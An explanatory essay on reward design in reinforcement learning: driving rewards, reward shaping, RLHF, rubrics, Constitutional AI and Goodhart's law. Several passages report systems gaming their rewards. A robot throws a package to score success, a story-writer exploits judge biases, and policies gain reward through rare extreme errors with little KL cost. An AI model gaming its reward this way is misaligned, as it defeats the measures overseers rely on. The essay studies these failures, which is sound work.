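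They then worked out how many kilometres a driver would have to average per crash for each of the nine rewards to score driving above not driving. Even the strictest reward would score driving above not driving for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, since Knox and colleagues got it by multiplying the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37, but the gap is large enough that a rough estimate is enough. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game.

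Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties lenient. A car that is just starting to learn crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that staying still scores better than driving, so it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, designers should decide how much risk to accept separately from how to help the car learn.

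Official safety measures don't provide a ready-made reward either. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive between disengagements, which are moments when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who takes over to prevent collisions lowers this figure, so a safer test can look worse. Knox and colleagues also point out that such measures cover only distance and one type of bad event, leaving out factors such as passenger comfort, fuel and the effect on people outside the car.

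### Extra rewards that guide learning

In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the researchers also rewarded behaviour they thought would help the car drive well, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Designers do it because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the system little to learn from. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota, using a weighted sum of signals from the game as the reward. When OpenAI based the reward only on wins and losses, training was about ten times slower.

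The system may learn to pursue the hints in its reward at the expense of the goal. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team whose work Knox and colleagues reviewed acknowledged that its car took poor lines through bends because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to add hints in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

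γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

An example shows why the form matters. A car starts at A and can drive to B. From B it can continue to its destination, which gives a reward of 40 and ends the trip, or go back to A. The discount factor is 0.9. Without a bonus, driving straight to the destination has a return of 0.9 × 40 = 36, and going back and forth between A and B has a return of 0.

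Suppose the designer encourages progress by giving a reward of 9 whenever the car reaches B from A, with no penalty for going back. The direct trip now has a return of 9 + 36 = 45. Going back and forth between A and B forever has a return of 9 + (0.81 × 9) + (0.81² × 9) + …, or about 47.4, so the best policy is now to do that and never reach the destination.

With potentials, the designer can offer the same encouragement without creating the loop. If B has a potential of 10 and A and the destination have 0, reaching B still earns (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9. Leaving B, in either direction, now brings a penalty of 10. That penalty comes one step later, so the discount reduces it to 9, and every round trip between A and B adds nothing. The direct trip has a return of 9 + 0.9 × (40 − 10) = 36, the same as without the bonus.

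The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the system started. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that the bonus therefore preserves the ranking of all behaviours, good and bad, from the same starting point. It can change the ranking of behaviours that start in different places.

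This guarantee protects the original reward from the hints, so a designer first has to separate the two explicitly. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely and found that none did this or discussed such a guarantee.

### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues also asked the researchers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that answered had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the car drive and changed the reward until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues found the same habit beyond driving when they surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of these experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

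According to Mathewson, the designers of Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo first rewarded it for its speed around the track. The agent learned to follow behind fast opponents and collect the reward without risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking. The agent later beat champion players.

This process can produce a reward that suits the particular algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They compared 5,196 reward functions under different learning algorithms and settings, and ranked them by how well the trained agents fed themselves. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across set-ups. A reward that works well in testing may therefore fail when somebody changes the learning rate.

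They then asked 30 practitioners to train the best agent they could in the same world. Although the reward had only four numbers to set, 68% of the practitioners overfitted it to their choice of algorithm or settings. Worse, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy didn't do the task, a flaw they could easily miss while their agents were still imperfect.

Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to the practitioners' tendency to judge how good each situation was on its own, while the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards. For example, a point for every minute of safe driving looks right for any single minute, but a car that maximises its total will take the longest route it can find.

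Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer can freely tune shaping rewards, provided they are separate from the true reward. A designer can also revise the true reward after learning something about the goal from watching the system. The fitness user who never thought to say that she dislikes nagging at dinner will probably think of it the first time it happens, and changing the reward then brings it closer to what she wants. It's riskier to change the reward merely because the new version trains better.

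A different response is to build systems that treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose this in *Inverse Reward Design*. If a designer wrote a delivery robot's reward while thinking of pavements and grass, the lack of a penalty for ice is weak evidence that the robot should cross it. A robot that reasons this way can go around the ice. The paper's experiments suggest that such caution helps prevent side effects from badly specified rewards. Booth and colleagues' observations support the premise, since many practitioners write rewards that give only a rough indication of the task.

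### Scoring a reward against a person's preferences

The crash test checks one ranking at a time. Muslimani and colleagues combine many such checks into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks sample behaviours, and the reward function ranks the same samples by their return. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for the exact reverse.

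In their driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash therefore has an expected return of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It is fairly high despite this dangerous mistake because it gives every pair equal weight, so a dangerous mistake lowers it no more than a trivial one.

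To find out whether the coefficient helps designers, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the same hungry and thirsty agent. The practitioners saw a ranking of 12 sample runs, which the researchers had produced from the task's performance measure to stand in for an expert's opinion. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their ratings of how demanding the work was fell from 3.19 on a seven-point scale to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart as well. Three practitioners made no mistakes even without help.

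Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another group of 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the participant had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the participant had seen only the returns of the sample runs.

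These averages come from six people with the coefficient and five without it. The standard error for the group without it was also 0.20, as it would be if one person had designed a perfect reward and the other four had designed useless ones. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant by the usual test, so it is better evidence that the coefficient helps than of how much it helps. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

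Somebody also has to supply the preferences, and the score covers only the behaviours in the sample. Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 varied runs gave much the same scores as 1,200 in their grid world, but a car can go wrong in many more ways than an agent looking for food and water. If people are going to compare behaviours anyway, a designer may prefer to train a reward model on their comparisons instead of choosing weights.

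### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, made this approach popular. It gives a language model a description of the task and prompts it to write several reward functions as code. It then trains a policy on each one, keeps the best reward function and prompts the language model to improve it, using statistics about how each part of the reward changed during training.

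*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems of this type and shows one round of Eureka in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions. The best produced a policy that succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights rather than the structure of the reward, much as human designers do.

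When a language model writes rewards to train a robot, the system needs a separate score to choose which reward to keep. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy does best on the benchmark's measure of success, such as the share of attempts in which the robot presses the button. A person has already defined that measure, so the language model doesn't have to define success.

A success measure can leave out how the robot should do the task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was told to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. This counted as a success because the package reached the target.

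The Reward Design Agent uses a model that can interpret images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, then uses videos of each trained robot to score how far it completed each subtask, from 0 to 1. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises it to fix the faults the model describes. In one round, the robot leaned on the package with its torso instead of using both hands. The model rewrote the reward so that the robot got no reward for moving the package forward unless both hands were touching it.

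Lee and colleagues tested the Reward Design Agent and Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, and had another model rate videos for how well each robot followed its instructions. On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and human-written rewards 0.25, though Eureka succeeded at the tasks slightly more often than the Reward Design Agent. On the tabletop tasks, the two automated systems were close, at 0.95 and 0.87, and human-written rewards scored 0.68. The comparison somewhat favours the Reward Design Agent, because a model watching videos chose its rewards and a similar model watching videos scored the results.

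For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched the robots and judged whether they had done the job. Their judgements matched the benchmark's scores fairly well on simple tabletop tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Some of what matters in these tasks doesn't show on video. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A judge working from video would also need the force readings.

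The benchmarks' own scores had faults too. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't an accident of training, the researchers programmed one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned comparable scores on tasks meant to measure walking and crawling.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that stronger systems will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless designers include naturalness in the score. Somebody then has to judge naturalness, and the two raters agreed much less about it (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83).

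## Can the metric be learned from people's judgements instead?

People can often compare two outcomes without being able to put a number on either. Designers can therefore have a program learn the reward from what people do, from their choices between examples, or from criteria they write in ordinary language.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning is given a reward and finds behaviour that scores well on it. For example, a carmaker could record how its customers drive and infer how they weigh speed against comfort.

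Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. Many do, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Suppose a woman drives to work along the coast instead of taking the motorway. She may enjoy the view or want to avoid the motorway toll, and a reward for either would explain her route. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't settle whether she cares about the view or the toll.

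Observing her under different conditions can help. If the motorway drops its toll and she still takes the coast road, she probably isn't taking it to save money. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a reward can be recovered by watching people pursue that same reward in sufficiently different environments, if their choices are noisy in a particular way.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

These methods assume that people act in their own interests, or at least depart from them in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. In their model, an observer sees only a person's actions, which a planner produces from a reward. The planner includes all the person's biases.

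Suppose the user of a fitness assistant spends every evening on the sofa. At least three explanations fit:

- she prefers the sofa and acts on that preference
- she would rather walk but gives in to tiredness
- she hates the sofa and always does the opposite of what she wants

Watching her in new situations doesn't show which reward is hers, because any reward fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. This could be serious for an assistant, because whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst one available.

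Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation, but the third is about as simple as the first. A programmer can turn one into the other just by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it. Another very simple explanation gives the woman a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational by definition.

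A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. They concede that this part of their argument is a conjecture, and that what counts as simple depends on the programming language.

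People still routinely judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. For example, if the woman says she wishes she had gone for a walk, most of us would believe her, even though she spent the evening on the sofa. But talking is also behaviour, so a program would need an assumption about when to trust what people say.

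Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A program built on this assumption would give more weight to a decision the woman thought about for an hour than to one she made while exhausted. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

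### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a human behaviour, so a program can draw inferences from it. Inverse reward design uses this idea, and can lead a delivery robot to avoid ice when its designer thought only of pavements and grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. The program considers many candidates for the true reward. For each one, it calculates how good the behaviour produced by the written reward would have been in that setting, and uses the result to update the candidate's probability:

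P(candidate | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | candidate) × P(candidate)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If two candidates differ only in how they score ice, and the designer's setting had no ice, they explain the written reward equally well. The program therefore stays as uncertain about ice as before.

Suppose three equally likely candidates score a shortcut across the ice at −10, 0 and +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average will take the shortcut to save a minute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst candidate, so it goes around the ice as long as the detour lowers its score by less than 10. It will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as, in their example, a giant pot of gold.

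They tested this in small grid worlds with lava that the designer had not planned for. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as a familiar type of terrain. The program considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the raw readings, and it was harder to find one that matched behaviour based on the classifier's labels.

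Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be asking the designer about the uncertain cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method further, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version that asks the user about states where its uncertainty is high. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) still lists the method and credits it with eliminating reward hacking. The original experiments don't support a claim that strong. They used simple weighted-sum rewards, and the program had to solve a planning problem as part of the inference, which takes a lot of computation in complicated environments. The method also can't find the true reward if nothing close to it is among the candidates.

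### Training a reward model on comparisons

Chatbot developers usually ask people for judgements directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

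P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

It is the two-option case of a more general model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score should exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the raters split evenly, the scores should be equal. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

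Training gradually adjusts these scores. Each recorded choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave that choice a low probability. If the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, a choice of A produces an adjustment with a strength of 0.25, and a choice of B produces one in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.75. If raters choose A three times as often as B, the adjustments cancel out and the scores settle.

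The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the two differences add up to about 2.20, so A should beat C by 9 to 1. Real raters may not be so consistent.

The developers train the chatbot with the reward model's scores as the reward, but past a certain point this training makes its answers worse.

Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that both methods fix the preferences when the developers collect the data. The chatbot keeps following those preferences as its users and the world change, unless someone collects new feedback.

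### When raters disagree

A 75% preference for A could come from people who all find the choice difficult and pick A three times in four, or from a population where three quarters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same difference in score between A and B in both cases, because it treats disagreement as noise.

A reward model trained on people's choices between answers can miss serious harm, because each choice counts as one vote however strongly the rater feels. Suppose answer A includes a blunt remark about the user's weight, which motivates 60% of raters slightly more than answer B does but badly hurts the other 40%. The odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, so A scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If we count the slight benefit as 1 and the harm as −10, the average effect of choosing A is (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 10) = −3.4. The scores would be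 the same if the 40% had merely found A a little dull.

The scores have further odd properties when there are more than two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines disagreeing raters' judgements in the same way as the Borda count. In this voting rule, each rater ranks the answers, and an answer gets one point for every answer ranked below it.

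Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to both alternatives. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 raters claim that B is worse than C, B falls to 80 points and C rises to 100, so A wins with 120. This is a reason to worry about feedback from groups that want to influence a chatbot.

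*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer, so a cautious developer could avoid it. In the paper's experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden differences between raters and made the chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules. But developers can know that people disagree without knowing how strongly they feel. To find out, they would have to ask further questions, such as whether the 40% would prefer even a useless answer to A.

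### Whose judgements should count?

A well-known argument for adding up everyone's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955, he considered a decision-maker who satisfies the axioms of expected utility and always prefers one option to another if everyone else does. He proved that if everyone else satisfies the axioms too, and they all share the same beliefs, the decision-maker's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But calculating this sum requires measuring how strongly people feel on a common scale, and choices between two answers don't provide this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such scale also needs a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't supply.

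They suggest giving some people more say on some questions. To judge whether an answer is harmful, developers could choose raters from the groups it is most likely to harm, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects. When raters disagree sharply, developers could even use only the judgement of whoever objects most. In the example of the remark about weight, this rule would choose B. It would also let one very sensitive rater block an answer that helps everyone else, so it suits questions about serious harm better than questions about style.

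The question developers ask raters also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but whether the chatbot should do it also depends on the law and on what the stories' owners are entitled to.

### Grading against written criteria

People's choices between answers don't record their reasons, so some developers now write the reasons down in a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model then judges each answer against the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate rubric for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight.

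For example, a rubric for a question about knee pain might give 0.5 for telling the user when to see a doctor, 0.3 for asking how the pain started and 0.2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 0.7. An answer that doesn't say when to see a doctor can still get 0.5, even if that advice was essential.

An automatic verifier can be treated as a rubric with one criterion, whether the final answer is correct. Rubrics can therefore supplement verifiers as well as replace them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that some researchers use them to penalise mathematical reasoning that is faulty but reaches the right answer. In another study it covers, combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

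Rubrics are most useful for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that training on a fixed rubric soon stopped helping. The system had learned to exploit the judge's biases, so the rubric score kept rising even though the stories did not consistently get better.

They made two changes. First, the judge compares the system's stories in pairs instead of giving each one a mark. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, and the method relies on the fact that recognising a good story is often easier than writing one. If the system writes eight stories and one beats five of the other seven on a criterion, that story's reward for the criterion is 5/7.

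Second, they add a new criterion every 100 training steps, so the system never trains for long on the same target. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. With three criteria, the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½.

On one fiction benchmark, another language model judged the new method's stories better than the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories produced after training on a fixed rubric. On a second writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3 points, and the original model scored 77.0. Human readers preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is evidence that the training as a whole improved the stories, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer them to stories produced by training on a fixed rubric.

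Rewarding pairwise wins also makes training harder to monitor. Every win for one story is a loss for another, so the average reward in each batch is always 0.5, however good the stories are. Developers need a separate test to tell whether the system is improving.

### From written principles to a training signal

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from general principles, such as a rule against helping people cause harm. A language model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the developers train a reward model on those comparisons, much as they would on human choices.

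The first stage trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers, without a metric for how well they comply with the principle. The second stage does produce a metric, but it depends on the judge as well as the principle, because an instruction like "be honest" has to be interpreted before it can be applied to a text. One judge might accept a tactful omission that another marks as deceptive, so the same answer could receive different rewards under the same principle. Rubrics have this problem too, though less so when their criteria are specific.

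People can read and argue about written principles, which is an advantage over a reward model's internal weights. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses Collective Constitutional AI, which draws its principles from public deliberation so that they reflect a range of views and people can revise them later. The public chooses only the wording, though, and how the principles apply to each answer still depends on the judge model.

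### Are preferences a good guide to values?

Methods based on comparisons assume that preferences can stand in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this assumption to the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat preferences as basic, because people form them from reasons and values.

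Two raters might both prefer a short answer that points out a flaw in a business plan, one because she values honesty and the other because he likes short answers. Their shared choice doesn't show that they would disagree about a long, honest answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that current training treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. A rater's dislike of bullet points can therefore count as much as her objection to being deceived.

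A defender of preferences can reply that more varied comparisons would separate honesty from brevity, just as removing the toll helped explain the woman's route. This works for qualities that are easy to vary, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that values such as helpfulness are more complicated than features of a text. To judge whether an answer is helpful, someone has to work out what the user is trying to achieve and whether the answer brings her closer to it. They think language models may have learned roughly how people use such concepts, which also makes rubrics and written principles possible.

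Choices are also hard to interpret when people have no clear preference. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. He may prefer Lisbon, be indifferent, or find the cities too different to rank. His choice is the same in each case, so a system trained on it can't distinguish them. According to the paper, preference-based methods are still likely to remain important, partly because there is so much data about people's behaviour.

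Preferences also change, and the system may change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while they interact with a system. If the only test is whether users get what they say they want, a chatbot that persuades them to want less passes as easily as one that serves them well. Developers could aim for what users would want if they were better informed, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover every case. Someone who takes up a new way of life may come to want different things without being better informed, and the system then needs some other basis for deciding whether to serve the old preferences or the new ones.

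They also doubt that raters are reporting their preferences. When a rater says which of two answers follows the instructions better, she is applying a standard, just as a dog show judge can pick a winner she wouldn't want to own. On this view, developers already train chatbots to meet standards for a particular role, but describe this as satisfying preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to make this explicit. They accept a learned reward for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. But they think a general assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people it affects. For instance, it would help someone think through a hard choice without claiming to know the right answer, and it would refuse requests to harm others.

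This proposal changes the question developers ask, but they would still need a metric. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name human feedback and Constitutional AI among the ways to teach such standards, and both usually turn judgements into a reward. The practical gain is that raters would know which standard they were applying, and other people could dispute that standard.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but objects to negotiating the standards. If many of the people involved hold harmful values, a fair negotiation may endorse those values. The paper proposes that developers begin with a non-negotiable minimum standard, and accepts that this would overrule many preferences people actually have. But somebody would have to write that minimum, and those who reject it could reasonably ask why the writer's judgement should count for more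 than theirs.

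## Why does a metric part from the goal when a system maximises it?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about Britain's attempts to control its money supply. Officials had relied on stable relationships in past economic data, but those relationships broke down when officials used them to set policy. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Karwowski, Hayman et al., *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Goodhart's law is better known in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it roughly that way in a 1997 article about audits of British universities.

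In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity that officials wanted to monitor. School tests were one of his examples. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

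In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A fitness watch can illustrate each of them:

- regressional: a high score is partly luck, so the best of fifty fitness apps in one trial will probably do less well in the next
- extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it, so 8,000 steps a day is healthier than 2,000 but 60,000 would injure most people
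- causal: raising the metric doesn't bring about the goal, so a drug that slows the heart gives its user the resting heart rate of a fit person without making her fit
- adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the metric, so if an insurer offers discounts for steps, some customers will strap the watch to the dog

Some of these causes only make the score overstate how well the system meets the goal, while others can leave people worse off than if nobody had used the metric.

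### When the error is only noise

Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error in measuring it. If V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, each contributes half of the score on average, so an outcome that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. On average, then, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. If the variances differ, that share is the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. For example, if the error has three times the variance of the true value, a quarter of the gain is real on average.

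For example, suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If V and X each have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is about 4.6 on average, and its true value is about 2.3. If the program could choose by true value instead, the winner's true value would be about 3.2 on average. With only ten answers, the highest-scoring one would have an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1.

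Noise of this kind makes the score a poor predictor of an answer's quality, but it is no reason to stop optimising, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is still better, on average, than the highest-scoring of ten.

### Rare errors that are very large

Errors can follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential decay as the value rises. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, which is why a single day can wipe out years of ordinary gains.

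If two independent bell-curve quantities have a very large sum, both are probably fairly large, but if the quantities are heavy-tailed, one is probably enormous and the other ordinary. So when the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, an enormous score mostly indicates an enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a system accepts only outcomes that score above a threshold, their expected true value falls back to the average for all outcomes as the threshold keeps rising. The theorem requires the true value to have a much lighter tail than the error. If both had the same heavy tail, half of the expected gain would still be real, by the same symmetry as before.

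This matters for a safeguard that chatbot developers commonly use. They start from a trained language model and subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from it, because the reward model is most likely to be accurate for answers like those it learned from. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new policy P and the starting policy Q:

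KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum covers every possible answer x. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives high probability to answers the starting policy would rarely produce.

When the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward a lot while incurring very little divergence penalty. Suppose the starting policy produces an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t³. The new policy produces errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, and the divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead produced errors above a million one time in 100,000, the average reward would again rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so their true quality wouldn't have improved.

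If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and even a moderate penalty would outweigh the gain from the trick. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not find the exploit. The low-divergence policies are one family among many that score well, and the researchers think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more pessimistic when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, as some do. The system can then change only by a limited amount, and once its reward is large, it can gain more by making a few errors more extreme than by improving ordinary answers.

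Developers could cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This is harmless if extreme rewards were never part of the goal, but a share-trading program with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

To test whether real reward models have this problem, Kwa and colleagues used an open-source one to score 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for text that would earn extreme rewards. If the chatbot had used the best text from this search in 1% of its answers, divergence would have risen by about 13 units and the average reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against heavy tails in that model, but the search could cover only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

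Selecting hard on a metric can fail even when its error has light tails, if the size of the error depends on quality. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but is very noisy about mediocre ones, with error that averages zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting hard on the score picks mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues give a precise version of this example, in which the true gain again shrinks to zero.

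### Curves for reward models

Experiments on chatbots had already shown that the true score can fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model, the "gold" model, to represent what people really want. They trained proxy reward models to imitate it, then optimised answers against the proxies and tracked both scores.

One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the change in the gold score followed a simple curve:

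gain = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. With this formula, the peak always comes at half the value of d at which the gain returns to zero.

For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. In the example, the gain therefore peaks when the program picks the best of about 150 answers and disappears at about 24 million. The example's coefficients are invented, but they show why best-of-n is fairly gentle, since it takes a very large number of answers to move far from the starting policy.

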